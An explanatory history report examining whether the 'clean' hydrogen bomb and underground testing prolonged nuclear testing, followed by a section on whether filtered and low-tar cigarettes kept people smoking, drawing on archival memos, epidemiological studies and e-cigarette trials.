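The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed America's reactors, also developed and tested the country's nuclear weapons. Until 1962 it set off most of its test bombs in the open air, and the radioactive fallout turned much of the public against testing. American officials responded with a "clean" hydrogen bomb, meant to produce less fallout, and with underground testing. The clean bomb delayed a halt to testing by about a year at most. Underground testing protected people much better, but it also relieved most of the pressure on governments to stop, and testing continued for almost thirty years.

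### Where fallout comes from

Nuclear weapons release energy in two ways. Fission splits heavy atoms, such as uranium and plutonium, into fragments, most of which are radioactive. Fusion joins forms of hydrogen into helium, which is not radioactive. *Fallout* is the radioactive material that falls back to earth after an explosion, and most of it comes from fission.

A hydrogen bomb uses both fission and fusion. A small fission bomb ignites the fusion fuel, which in most designs is surrounded by a layer of uranium. Fusion releases fast particles called neutrons, which split the uranium. This cheaply adds a lot of energy but also produces most of the fallout. According to the encyclopedia article *Thermonuclear weapon*, common American designs get more than 80% of their energy from this uranium. Designers can replace the uranium with a metal that does not split, such as lead, but this makes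 the bomb less powerful.

Fallout also depends on the height of the explosion. In February 1954 the United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton that of a thousand tons.) The explosion dug a crater in a coral island and threw up millions of tons of powdered coral, which settled as radioactive ash up to 220 miles away, according to Time's *Measured Fall-Out*. Some fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them later died. A bomb that explodes high in the air picks up much less soil, and its finest particles stay in the stratosphere and settle slowly and thinly over the whole world.

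A 5-megaton bomb that got 95% of its energy from fusion would still get 250 kilotons from fission. The Hiroshima bomb, which used only fission, yielded about 15 kilotons, so this "clean" bomb would produce about 17 times as much radioactive debris. The table compares it with two real tests.

| Bomb | Total yield | Share from fission | Yield from fission | In Hiroshima bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
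| Worked example | 5 megatons | 5% | 250 kilotons | 17 |
| Tewa (American, 1956) | 5 megatons | 87% | 4,350 kilotons | 290 |
| Largest Soviet test (1961) | 50 megatons | 3% | 1,500 kilotons | 100 |

The Soviet bomb had one of the lowest fission shares of any weapon ever tested, but it was so large that it still produced six times as much fission debris as the bomb in the example. Similarly, a country that replaced each Tewa with seventeen clean bombs would have barely reduced its fission debris.

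Fusion also leaves some radioactivity, because its neutrons make the surrounding air, soil and water radioactive. Gregg Herken's notes for chapter 19 of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* describe an idea for trapping the neutrons inside the bomb with boron. A weapons designer told Herken that this leads "back where you started from," because the neutrons would first have to be slowed by something rich in hydrogen, such as polyethylene, which the explosion would turn into radioactive carbon.

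### "An absolutely clean bomb"

The AEC denied that its tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts, especially about strontium-90, a fission product that gets into food and collects in bones. In 2001, two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). By 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, was calling for an end to hydrogen bomb tests.

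On 19 July 1956 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, announced that the tests under way in the Pacific had taught much "not only from a military point of view, but from a humanitarian aspect". He said widespread danger from fallout was "not a necessary complement to the use of large nuclear weapons", but gave few details. Part of the reduction in fallout came from exploding bombs higher up. The AEC had also just tested Navajo, a bomb of about 4.5 megatons that got about 5% of its yield from fission. The day after Strauss's statement, it tested Tewa, which got most of its yield from fission.

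Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with an article titled "The 'Humanitarian' H-Bomb". He thought it mad to call such a weapon humanitarian. A clean 5-megaton bomb would still destroy a city with blast and fire.

Eisenhower found the idea more persuasive. On 24 June 1957 Strauss brought three scientists from the AEC's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to the White House for a 45-minute conference, according to Time. They were Edward Teller, a leading inventor of the hydrogen bomb; Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate in physics; and Mark Mills. They told the president that a few more years of testing would give him a bomb with almost no fallout. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb".

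John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was sceptical and wrote to urge Eisenhower not to change his position on a test ban. Eisenhower had also suggested sharing the clean design with the Soviet Union, which would have made sense if the aim was to protect humanity from fallout. Teller asked an aide to tell the president that sharing it was a bad idea.

The meeting made Eisenhower more willing to go on testing, but he did not give up on a ban. On 9 August he approved Hardtack, a large test series planned for 1958, according to the *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957). Later that month he offered to suspend testing for up to two years as part of a wider disarmament agreement. In 1958 his new science advisers told him that inspectors could monitor a ban and that stopping would preserve America's lead. On 22 August he announced a halt, fourteen months after meeting Teller and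 Lawrence. The clean bomb can explain at most fourteen months of delay, and probably less, since the armed forces wanted Hardtack anyway to develop missile warheads. Greene, in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, argues that Eisenhower was disappointed to leave office without a treaty.

### Propaganda or strategy?

Many historians have treated the clean bomb as propaganda, with good evidence. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that making bombs cleaner meant sacrificing yield, and Strauss ignored him. A 1954 Los Alamos study had found that a clean version of one bomb might lose 66% to 75% of its power. Herbert York, the director at Livermore, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The early designs weighed six and eight tons, far too much for the missiles then being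 planned. The AEC prepared to demonstrate a clean bomb to foreign observers in 1958, then cancelled the demonstration.

The most revealing document is *Memorandum to the President* (Dearborn, 1958), written to Eisenhower by a White House aide. It began with the importance of making the world understand "the positive value of continued U.S. nuclear testing". In an attached paper, John Morse, a navy captain on the AEC's staff, conceded that clean weapons were still "embryonic", that the stockpile contained none and that the military showed little interest in them, nineteen months after Strauss had announced progress on clean weapons.

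The memo also supports the view that clean weapons were a serious strategic project, since Morse was arguing in secret with his own side and had little reason to pretend. He worried that America had come to depend on weapons it couldn't use. If any nuclear explosion would contaminate allies and neutral countries, a president could not use a nuclear weapon against a small Soviet attack in Europe, and Morse thought the country could not afford enough conventional forces instead. He believed clean weapons of every size would make a limited nuclear war possible. His argument was part of a wider move in the 1950s away from threatening all-out retaliation for every attack.

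Officials also kept working on the idea after the publicity faded. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss in 1958, said that America's clean bombs were too large for the battlefield and that it needed smaller ones, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. *Ripple* (Grams, 2021) quotes a White House discussion of a design that one participant called "inherently clean". McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the design was probably the most important technical development of the 1962 tests.

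It is uncertain whether any ordinary clean bombs entered the stockpile after 1958; according to the encyclopedia article, the United States tested them and "possibly deployed" them. The clearest case of deployment is the W71, a warhead the army briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy incoming missiles. Its designers kept the fission share low because fission debris would have blinded the defenders' radar.

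The clean bomb project was therefore real, but it could not yet support the claims Strauss and Teller made for it. Their argument was also hard to rebut, because only more tests could produce a clean bomb. Morse wrote that stopping tests would perpetuate the danger from the dirty weapons already in the stockpile. By this reasoning, the hazard of nuclear weapons was a reason to continue testing them.

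### Rationing the fallout

The test halt that Eisenhower announced began at the end of October 1958 and lasted almost three years, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a permanent ban. They quickly got stuck on underground tests, which shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. In the summer of 1958, a conference of experts in Geneva had concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. American scientists then argued that a country secretly testing could muffle an explosion a hundredfold by setting it off in a huge cavern. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would spy.

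Some American officials were already looking for an agreement that would limit fallout but let testing continue. A July 1958 proposal in the State Department's records offered two versions. In the first, each superpower could release 1 megaton of fission fallout a year beyond its test sites. That would have allowed four of the clean bombs in the worked example, or less than a quarter of one test like Tewa. In the second, neither could release any, which "would permit underground testing by everyone". Part of the case for the plan was that the United States could go on developing tactical weapons, clean weapons and lighter warheads for missiles. Dearborn had made a similar suggestion in February, to test only underground or with clean bombs.

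The Soviet Union broke the halt on 1 September 1961. In the next sixty days it set off thirty bombs in the atmosphere, with more explosive power than all previous tests by all countries combined. Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground within two weeks and in the atmosphere the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and people began to worry about fallout again. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to reach some agreement quickly.

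### The treaty of 1963

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in ten days on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but countries could continue testing underground if no radioactive debris spread beyond their borders. The treaty did not provide for inspections, because each side could detect the other's open-air tests from outside the country.

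The US Senate had to consent, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would probably have defeated the treaty. In April the chiefs had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep America ahead. They now agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, known as safeguards. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history published by the scientific body that advises the US government, the president had to promise to:

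- run a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- keep the weapons laboratories strong
- stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- improve methods of detecting other countries' tests.

Kennedy accepted, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Under the first safeguard, the United States could adopt a partial test ban only if it committed to more testing. This evidence is as clear as that on nuclear insurance, where companies said in advance what they needed before they would build. Here the chiefs demanded the assurance. The public wanted an end to fallout and got it without any promise to stop developing weapons.

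### After the tests went underground

Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, counted 1,051 American tests, including 24 held jointly with Britain. Of these, 215 were in the atmosphere or under water and 836 were underground, 116 of them before the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 221 Soviet tests before the treaty, and Russia's official total of 715 leaves 494 after it. The Soviet figures come from separate records, so the comparison is approximate.

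| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | 331 | 720 |
| Soviet tests | 221 | 494 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each held more than twice as many tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as before it, but over a longer period. The American average rose from about 18 tests a year to about 25, or from about 22 to 25 if the 1958 to 1961 halt is excluded. The treaty therefore hardly changed how often the United States tested, but American tests became smaller. About 141 of the 180 megatons the country exploded in all its tests went off in the atmosphere, almost all between 1952 and 1962.

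The United States had also stopped testing in the atmosphere before it signed the treaty. It held its last atmospheric test on 4 November 1962, after a rush of 98 tests that year in expectation of a ban. The treaty made this halt permanent, and Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event".

Underground explosions sometimes leaked, which engineers call *venting*. In April 1966, a cloud from an American test called Pin Stripe escaped through a crack and drifted toward the Midwest. Officials in Nevada switched a dairy herd to stored feed to keep the cows from eating contaminated grass. The worst American case was Baneberry, on 18 December 1970. Radioactive gas and particles burst from the ground, rose to 8,000 feet and drifted as far as Canada. The test controller issued a warning too late, and radiation reached a camp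 that housed hundreds of workers. The AEC halted underground tests for six months while it improved containment, then resumed them, as researchers later did after the pauses in recombinant DNA and influenza experiments.

Soviet tests leaked more often, and the Soviet government spent little to prevent leaks. The treaty's negotiators had not settled what counted as "radioactive debris", so Moscow interpreted the ban as covering only particles, while Washington thought it covered gases too. The two governments complained to each other about leaks only in private. In December 1971 an American official, Holsey Handyside, described a "gentlemen's agreement" against publicizing them. He told a British diplomat that Washington wanted better Soviet containment partly because leaks stirred up opposition to "all nuclear testing". Containment made testing safer, and American officials also valued it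 because it kept testing acceptable.

Still, fallout fell sharply. The UN committee that studies radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By 2000 it had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts, even though France had tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The increase in underground tests did not cancel out this gain because they released almost nothing beyond their sites. If each test had been only somewhat cleaner, more testing could have offset the improvement.

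The treaty did much less for people who opposed testing because testing produced new weapons. In the 1950s the same campaign had opposed both fallout and new weapons, and fallout had given ordinary families a personal reason to join. The treaty removed that reason. In the preamble, the parties promised to seek an end to all tests, but according to the National Academies, the treaty reduced the pressure for a full ban at home and abroad, and governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years.

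### Could they have banned all tests in 1963?

The two sides were close on the number of inspections, the figure they argued about most. Khrushchev offered two or three a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy eventually came down to seven. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

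The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on how to verify a full test ban. American officials wanted elaborate inspections, but the Soviet government had never allowed foreigners that much access. The Americans also asked for eight to ten automatic earthquake detectors on each side's territory, and the Soviets offered three. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and powerful members of Congress. Khrushchev told visitors that offering three inspections had used up his political credit, and he withdrew the offer on 2 July, before the Moscow talks began. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Negotiators barely discussed a full ban in Moscow, and the National Academies conclude that it was clearly out of reach that month.

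Negotiators could not have won a full ban in 1963, so the better criticism of the limited treaty is that it made a ban harder to get later. President Carter reopened the talks in 1977, and negotiators drafted most of a treaty. They settled the inspection dispute by letting each country request an inspection and requiring the other to accept or explain why not. The American laboratories opposed the draft, and military officers worried that ageing weapons might become unreliable. Carter put the treaty off because he needed the military's support for a separate agreement on missiles, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended both efforts. If the public had been as frightened as it was in 1962, it might have pushed him to move faster, though that might not have changed the Soviet decision to invade.

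Without the limited treaty, the outcome might also have been worse. The superpowers could have resumed atmospheric tests whenever a crisis gave them a reason, as they did in 1961. The public might then have forced a full ban, but only after more fallout.

### What ended most testing

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten Hiroshima bombs. Nixon wanted a foreign policy success during the Watergate scandal, and the negotiators set the limit high enough to avoid disputes over detection and allow plenty of testing. Some supporters of a full ban called the limit meaningless. The United States did not ratify the agreement until 1990, but both countries said they would observe it in the meantime. The limit made explosions smaller but did not stop them, and American tests averaged 23 a year in the 1970s and 17 a year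 in the 1980s.

Politics ended Soviet and US testing, and venting played a part. In February 1989 Soviet tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a mass movement against the test site. The Soviet government cancelled many of that year's planned tests and held its last test in October 1990. With the Cold War over, the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, over the administration's objections. The law allowed up to fifteen more tests after the moratorium, mainly for safety and reliability, and banned testing from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and conducted none of the permitted tests.

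The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Clinton attached safeguards much like Kennedy's, including strong laboratories and readiness to resume testing. But he replaced Kennedy's promise of continued test explosions with a programme to check old weapons through computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The laboratories could keep their money and scientists without exploding bombs, which weakened one of their main reasons for opposing a ban.

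The treaty has never entered into force, because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly carried out nuclear test explosions since 1996, the last in 2017.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, said the tests would check a weapon's other parts without a nuclear explosion. On 5 November President Putin told his officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test. Neither country had set off a nuclear explosion by the end of the year.

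## Did filtered and low-tar cigarettes keep people smoking?

Cigarette companies, like the designers of the "clean" bomb, answered a health scare by offering a cleaner version of the same product. They added filters in the 1950s and later sold brands that gave off less tar when a machine smoked them. People who switched to these brands took in about as much tar as before, but many believed they had cut their risk, and some would probably have quit otherwise. Americans have smoked less per person since the 1960s, so the evidence suggests that low-tar cigarettes slowed the decline but did not make smoking grow.

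### The scare and the filter

Tobacco smoke contains nicotine, the drug that makes smoking addictive, and *tar*, the sticky mixture of all the other particles except water. In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain reported that smokers were far more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer, and in 1953 American scientists produced tumours in mice by painting tar on their backs. Many people quit, and by government estimates the number of cigarettes smoked per American adult fell from about 3,900 in 1952 to about 3,550 in 1954.

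The companies responded with filters, which they advertised as scientific advances. Kent's early filter contained asbestos, whose makers would later defend its "controlled use". By 1963 more than half of American cigarettes had filters, and consumption had reached a record of more than 4,300 cigarettes per adult a year. Filters may have brought worried smokers back. But incomes and advertising also grew in those years and more women took up smoking, so the timing alone is weak evidence that filters raised consumption.

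Scientists outside the industry also expected filters to help, reasoning that if tar caused cancer, less tar should cause less cancer. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that the lower the tar and nicotine in smoke, "the less harmful would be the effect" (*Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had discouraged companies from advertising tar figures. That year it began to allow them if they came from a standard test, and in 1967 it started running the test itself.

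### How a machine smokes and how people smoke

The FTC's machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until a fixed length of butt remains. Tobacco industry researchers chose the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were alike. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually known as Monograph 13, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

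Manufacturers found many ways to lower the machine's reading. They used faster-burning paper so that the machine took fewer puffs, and longer wrappers around the filter so that it stopped sooner. Most importantly, they cut tiny ventilation holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. Air drawn in through these holes dilutes the smoke in each puff. The machine leaves the holes uncovered, but a smoker's lips or fingers can easily cover them, and most smokers do not know they are there.

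Average tar per cigarette, weighted by sales, fell from about 37 milligrams in 1950 to 22 in 1967 and 12 in 1997. According to the FTC's figures, brands rated at 15 milligrams or less rose from 3.6% of American sales in 1970 to 44.8% in 1980. Companies labelled most of these brands "light" or "ultra-light".

The tobacco itself had changed much less. Brands rated by machine at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams, while the average for American brands was 10.2. Smokers learned to get more of this nicotine by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, inhaling more deeply, covering the holes in the filter or smoking more cigarettes, which researchers call *compensation*. Smoke carries tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who kept up their nicotine intake also kept up their tar intake.

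If 40% of a puff is air drawn in through the filter's holes, a 35-millilitre puff contains only 21 millilitres of smoke. To get 35 millilitres of smoke, the smoker must draw 35 ÷ 0.6, or about 58 millilitres.

| Cigarette | Machine-rated tar | Air in each puff | Puff needed for 35 ml of smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 16 mg | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 10 mg | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light | 8 mg | 40% | 58 ml |
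| Carlton | 1 mg | 83% | 206 ml |

A smoker can compensate for the lower yield of Marlboro Lights by drawing only 10 millilitres, or about two teaspoons, more per puff than the testing machine does. Across 32 studies, people's puffs averaged 43 millilitres, with 34 seconds between them, so many smokers would compensate without trying.

Hardly anyone can take a 206-millilitre puff, so people who smoke the weakest brands have to get more smoke in other ways. In tests at Philip Morris, two smokers each drew nearly 1,400 millilitres from a single Carlton, almost five times as much as the FTC's machine would. Covering the holes also makes a large difference. When researchers taped over all the holes on a brand rated at 0.8 milligrams of tar and set the machine to take larger and more frequent puffs, it measured 11.7 milligrams. The same cigarette could therefore count as an ultra-light or a fairly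 strong light, depending on how someone smoked it.

Covering the holes matters less for the popular brands. When researchers had people smoke Marlboro Lights, carbon monoxide levels rose by about the same amount whether or not the holes were covered, because those holes admit little air. It is also unclear how many smokers cover them. Independent researchers judged from tar stains on discarded filters that more than half of the smokers of light and ultra-light brands covered at least some of the holes. Industry scientists looked for traces of saliva instead and found them on only 15% of British filters.

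The best evidence for compensation comes from measuring chemicals in smokers' bodies. Among people who have chosen their own brand, the brand's nicotine rating has little or no relation to the amount of cotinine, a product of nicotine, in their blood. In *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens*, Hecht likewise found that smokers of regular, light and ultra-light cigarettes took in similar amounts of cancer-causing chemicals. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switch to lower-nicotine brands of their own accord appear to compensate completely.

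Machine-measured tar was therefore a poor proxy, and legal limits on it did not make it a better one. When European governments set a maximum tar yield, Philip Morris complied mainly by adding ventilation. Ventilation in a regular Marlboro was 19.5% in Britain, compared with 10.2% in the United States.

### What the companies knew

Lawsuits against the industry made about 33 million pages of company records public. The records show that company scientists understood compensation early. In 1961 Hugh Wakeham of Philip Morris wrote that a smoker who switched to a highly filtered brand "winds up smoking more units" to get the same delivery. In 1975 another Philip Morris researcher reported that Marlboro smokers who were given Marlboro Lights took in no less smoke.

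The companies also found that people stopped buying cigarettes that actually delivered less nicotine. They began to design for "elasticity", their term for a cigarette's ability to give a low reading on the machine but a larger dose to a smoker who wanted one. A report of a 1968 industry research conference distinguished a "health-image (health reassurance)" cigarette from one with "minimal biological activity", and the companies went on to sell the first kind. They had experimented with filters that removed particular poisons and with catalysts, such as palladium, that reduced carcinogens, but they never sold a product scientifically proven to be less toxic. Advertising one as safer would have meant admitting that their other brands caused disease, and their lawyers feared the liability.

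Some employees had doubts. A list of questions drawn up at British American Tobacco in 1977 included whether the company should "cheat" smokers by "cheating" the official tables that ranked brands by tar. In 1974, a Philip Morris scientist had argued that the company had no moral duty to tell the FTC that smokers might get more tar than the ratings indicated. He wrote that health officials must already know, because they were urging people to take fewer puffs. His argument had some merit, since published papers had shown that puffing differently changed the yield. But the officials didn't have the companies' tests of their own brands on real smokers.

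The FTC took one brand to court, Brown & Williamson's Barclay. Its filter had plastic channels that smokers could block very easily, and competitors complained that its rating of 1 milligram of tar was misleading. The courts agreed in the 1980s that the standard test could not properly rate that filter. The competitors' ventilated brands also gave smokers more tar than the machine measured, for a similar reason, but the gap was smaller and they kept their ratings.

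These records are strong evidence of what executives and scientists knew and intended. They can't show how many smokers the reassurance kept from quitting.

### Did less tar mean less cancer?

Early studies of smokers seemed to confirm that lower tar was safer. *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* (1970) reported that people who had smoked filter cigarettes for over ten years needed to smoke more to develop lung cancer than smokers of regular brands did. The paper predicted that smokers in 1970 would have a lower risk than smokers in 1950, unless they smoked more. The risk of lung cancer keeps falling for 15 to 20 years after a person quits, so officials hoped that the benefit of lower tar would also grow over time.

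The benefit that early studies found from low-yield cigarettes did not show up in the death rates. Lung cancer deaths among white American men rose until 1990, and deaths among women were still rising in 2001, although women were more likely to smoke low-yield brands. Burns, Major and colleagues (2001) explain how the studies could have found a benefit anyway in *Smoking Lower Yield Cigarettes and Disease Risks*, a chapter of Monograph 13.

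Adjusting for the number of cigarettes people smoked could make light brands look safer than they were. Suppose a man smokes 20 strong cigarettes a day, switches to a light brand and goes up to 25 to get enough nicotine. His tar intake hasn't changed, but a study that adjusts for quantity compares him with people who smoke 25 strong cigarettes a day, so he looks healthier. People who chose low-tar brands also differed from other smokers. Many were worried about their health, and some later quit or cut down. Studies that didn't ask about their smoking again could attribute the benefits of quitting or cutting down to the low-tar cigarettes.

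The American Cancer Society followed two very large groups of people, one starting in 1959 and the other in 1982. Smokers in the second group smoked cigarettes with much lower ratings, but they had a higher risk of lung cancer than those in the first group who had smoked as many cigarettes for as many years. This comparison also has a weakness, because many people who found it easy to quit had done so by 1982, and the remaining smokers may have been more heavily addicted.

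In Monograph 13, the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence did not indicate any public health benefit from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. It put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed a benefit, because wrong advice could stop people from quitting. That was a sensible rule for giving advice, but it means the monograph did not prove that lower tar had no effect.

Three years later, Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004) tested the question more directly in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*. They used the Cancer Society's second group, with 364,239 men and 576,535 women aged 30 or over. They looked up the tar rating of the brand each smoker named in 1982 and counted lung cancer deaths over the next six years. The table gives each group's risk as a multiple of the risk for smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes, adjusted for age, education,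 diet, occupation and other differences.

| Brand smoked in 1982 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very low tar (7 mg or less) | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Low tar (8 to 14 mg) | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Medium tar (15 to 21 mg) | 1 | 1 |
| High tar, no filter (22 mg or more) | 1.44 | 1.64 |

The differences among the three kinds of filter cigarette could have been due to chance. Men who had quit between the ages of 35 and 54 had about a quarter of the risk of men who still smoked medium-tar brands.

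The researchers asked about smoking only once. People in the lowest-tar group had smoked their current brand for only four to five years on average, while lung cancer takes decades to develop. Harris had testified for people suing tobacco companies, and Thun had testified without pay. But the low-tar smokers were more likely to quit later, which should have made their brands look safer than they were, and the researchers still found no benefit.

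Their results also explain some of the evidence that lower-tar cigarettes were safer. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* combined 14 estimates from nine studies and found that smokers in the highest-tar groups had 1.42 times the lung cancer risk of those in the lowest. That comparison can mix the effects of two changes. Switching from unfiltered to filtered cigarettes probably reduced the risk somewhat, but switching from regular filter cigarettes to light ones, which companies were selling from the 1970s, seems to have made no difference.

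Young people who never smoked anything stronger than low-tar cigarettes may be an exception. *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* links this decline to lower tar yields. The link is tentative because the data describe whole generations rather than individual smokers, and few of the youngest women had died of lung cancer. Harris and colleagues could not test it because hardly any of their smokers had started on low-tar brands.

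The case for low-tar cigarettes was weaker from the start for diseases other than lung cancer. Thun and Burns note in *Health impact of "reduced yield" cigarettes* that even the studies that found less lung cancer did not find less of the other diseases. The US Surgeon General reported in 2004 that smokers' lung cancer risk had not declined as tar ratings fell. The Surgeon General's 2014 report concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had raised the risk of adenocarcinoma, a cancer that often begins deep in the lung. Ventilated filters are one suspected cause, because they dilute the smoke and people inhale diluted smoke more deeply.

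### Switching instead of quitting

If light cigarettes were about as dangerous as regular ones, their effect on total harm depended on whether they changed how many people smoked. The National Cancer Institute found that companies aimed these brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting, to keep them as customers.

Smokers believed the labels. *Public Understanding of Risk and Reasons for Smoking Low-Yield Products* (Weinstein, 2001) reports that only 16% of current smokers dismissed "light" as a meaningless advertising term, compared with 22% of former smokers. The National Academies found that people kept believing in the benefits of low-yield brands even as evidence against those benefits accumulated. *Are Smokers Adequately Informed* (Cummings, 2004) found that many smokers still did not know that switching to a low-tar or filtered cigarette did not make smoking less hazardous.

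But studies of quitting have reached opposite results. In a national survey in 2000, 37% of people who had ever smoked said they had used light brands to reduce their health risks. Hilary Tindle and colleagues estimated that their odds of having quit were about half those of people who had never used light brands. Harris and colleagues found that, among about 30,000 smokers whom the Cancer Society questioned again in 1992, those who had smoked low-tar brands ten years earlier were more likely to have quit.

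Neither result shows whether the cigarettes affected quitting. People who quit before light brands became common never had the chance to use them, which could make light brands seem to hinder quitting. People who choose low-tar brands because they worry about their health might be likely to quit anyway, which could make the brands seem to help. To settle the question, researchers would have to know what the same smokers would have done if light brands had not existed.

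National sales figures don't settle the question either. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell by only about 3% between 1970 and 1980, while low-tar brands were taking over the market, and it looks as if something was slowing the decline. But in the 1980s, when low-tar brands held more than half the market for most of the decade, consumption per adult fell by more than a quarter. Population growth kept the total number of cigarettes rising until 1981, when Americans bought about 640 billion.

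Because the cigarettes were hardly any safer, even a small delay in quitting would have done harm. Suppose, generously, that a light brand cut lung cancer risk by 10%, and that 100 middle-aged men switched to it. If a continuing smoker's risk is 1, their combined risk falls from 100 to 90. By the estimates of Harris and colleagues, a man who quits in middle age has a risk of about 0.23, so each quitter removes 0.77. Thirteen quitters would therefore remove as much risk as all 100 switchers. If more than 13 of the 100 would have quit without the light brand, it increased lung cancer deaths. If the brand gave no protection, one such man would be enough.

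The safety standard in the worked example early in the report made each site four times safer, so it could cause a good deal of growth before it did any harm. Low-tar cigarettes had almost no such margin. They probably caused additional deaths, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### The end of "light"

Health officials gave the low-tar cigarette much of its credibility. The National Cancer Institute, which later published Monograph 13, ran a research programme on less hazardous cigarettes from 1968 until the end of the 1970s. Officials had reason to recommend switching, since millions of smokers had tried to stop and failed, and the early studies were encouraging. Monograph 13 accepts the reasoning that less tar reaching smokers would mean less cancer. It attributes the officials' mistake to underestimating both the strength of nicotine addiction and the companies' ability to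 design cigarettes that got around the machine tests for tar.

In 1984, *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes* cited several studies in which smokers compensated almost completely, but the FTC kept its test for another 24 years.

The US government had sued the tobacco companies for fraud in 1999, and in August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had deceived the public for decades, including about light cigarettes. She ordered them to stop using terms like "light" and to publish corrections, though appeals delayed the corrections until 2017. In November 2008 the FTC withdrew the guidance that had let companies advertise its test results. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco and banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" from cigarette packs and advertising unless the FDA approved them. The ban took effect in 2010,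 and companies replaced the words with colours. Marlboro Lights, for example, became Marlboro Gold.

### Harm reduction without smoke

Supporters of *harm reduction*, which means making a dangerous habit safer for people who will not quit, think that low-tar cigarettes were a bad version of a good idea. Michael Russell, a British psychiatrist, argued in 1976 that people smoke for nicotine but die from tar. It follows that a cigarette with less of both will fail, because smokers will smoke harder to get the nicotine. A safer product has to supply nicotine without the tar, and e-cigarettes come much closer to this because they heat a liquid instead of burning tobacco.

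The argument for e-cigarettes is better than the one for low tar, and so is the evidence. In 2019 Peter Hajek and colleagues published a trial in which 886 people at English stop-smoking clinics received either e-cigarettes or a choice of products such as nicotine patches and gum. A year later, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, against 10% of the others. Cochrane, which combines the results of medical trials, has since concluded with high certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than patches and gum do. But 80% of the quitters in Hajek's e-cigarette group were still vaping after a year, and the effects of vaping for decades are unknown.

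The tobacco industry makes the same case, though it has an obvious financial interest in doing so. Noggle (2018), a poster for Philip Morris USA's parent company, Altria, reported that the share of smokers who thought vaping at least as harmful as smoking had grown from 44.9% to 59.0%. Smokers without that belief were more than twice as likely to have switched. That may be because accurate information helps people switch, or because people who have switched think better of the product. Altria bought a 35% stake in the e-cigarette maker Juul the same year.

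The strongest objection is that a product that is safer for each smoker can still reach many people who did not smoke to begin with. In 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students were vaping, many of them using Juul, though the figure had fallen below 8% by 2024.

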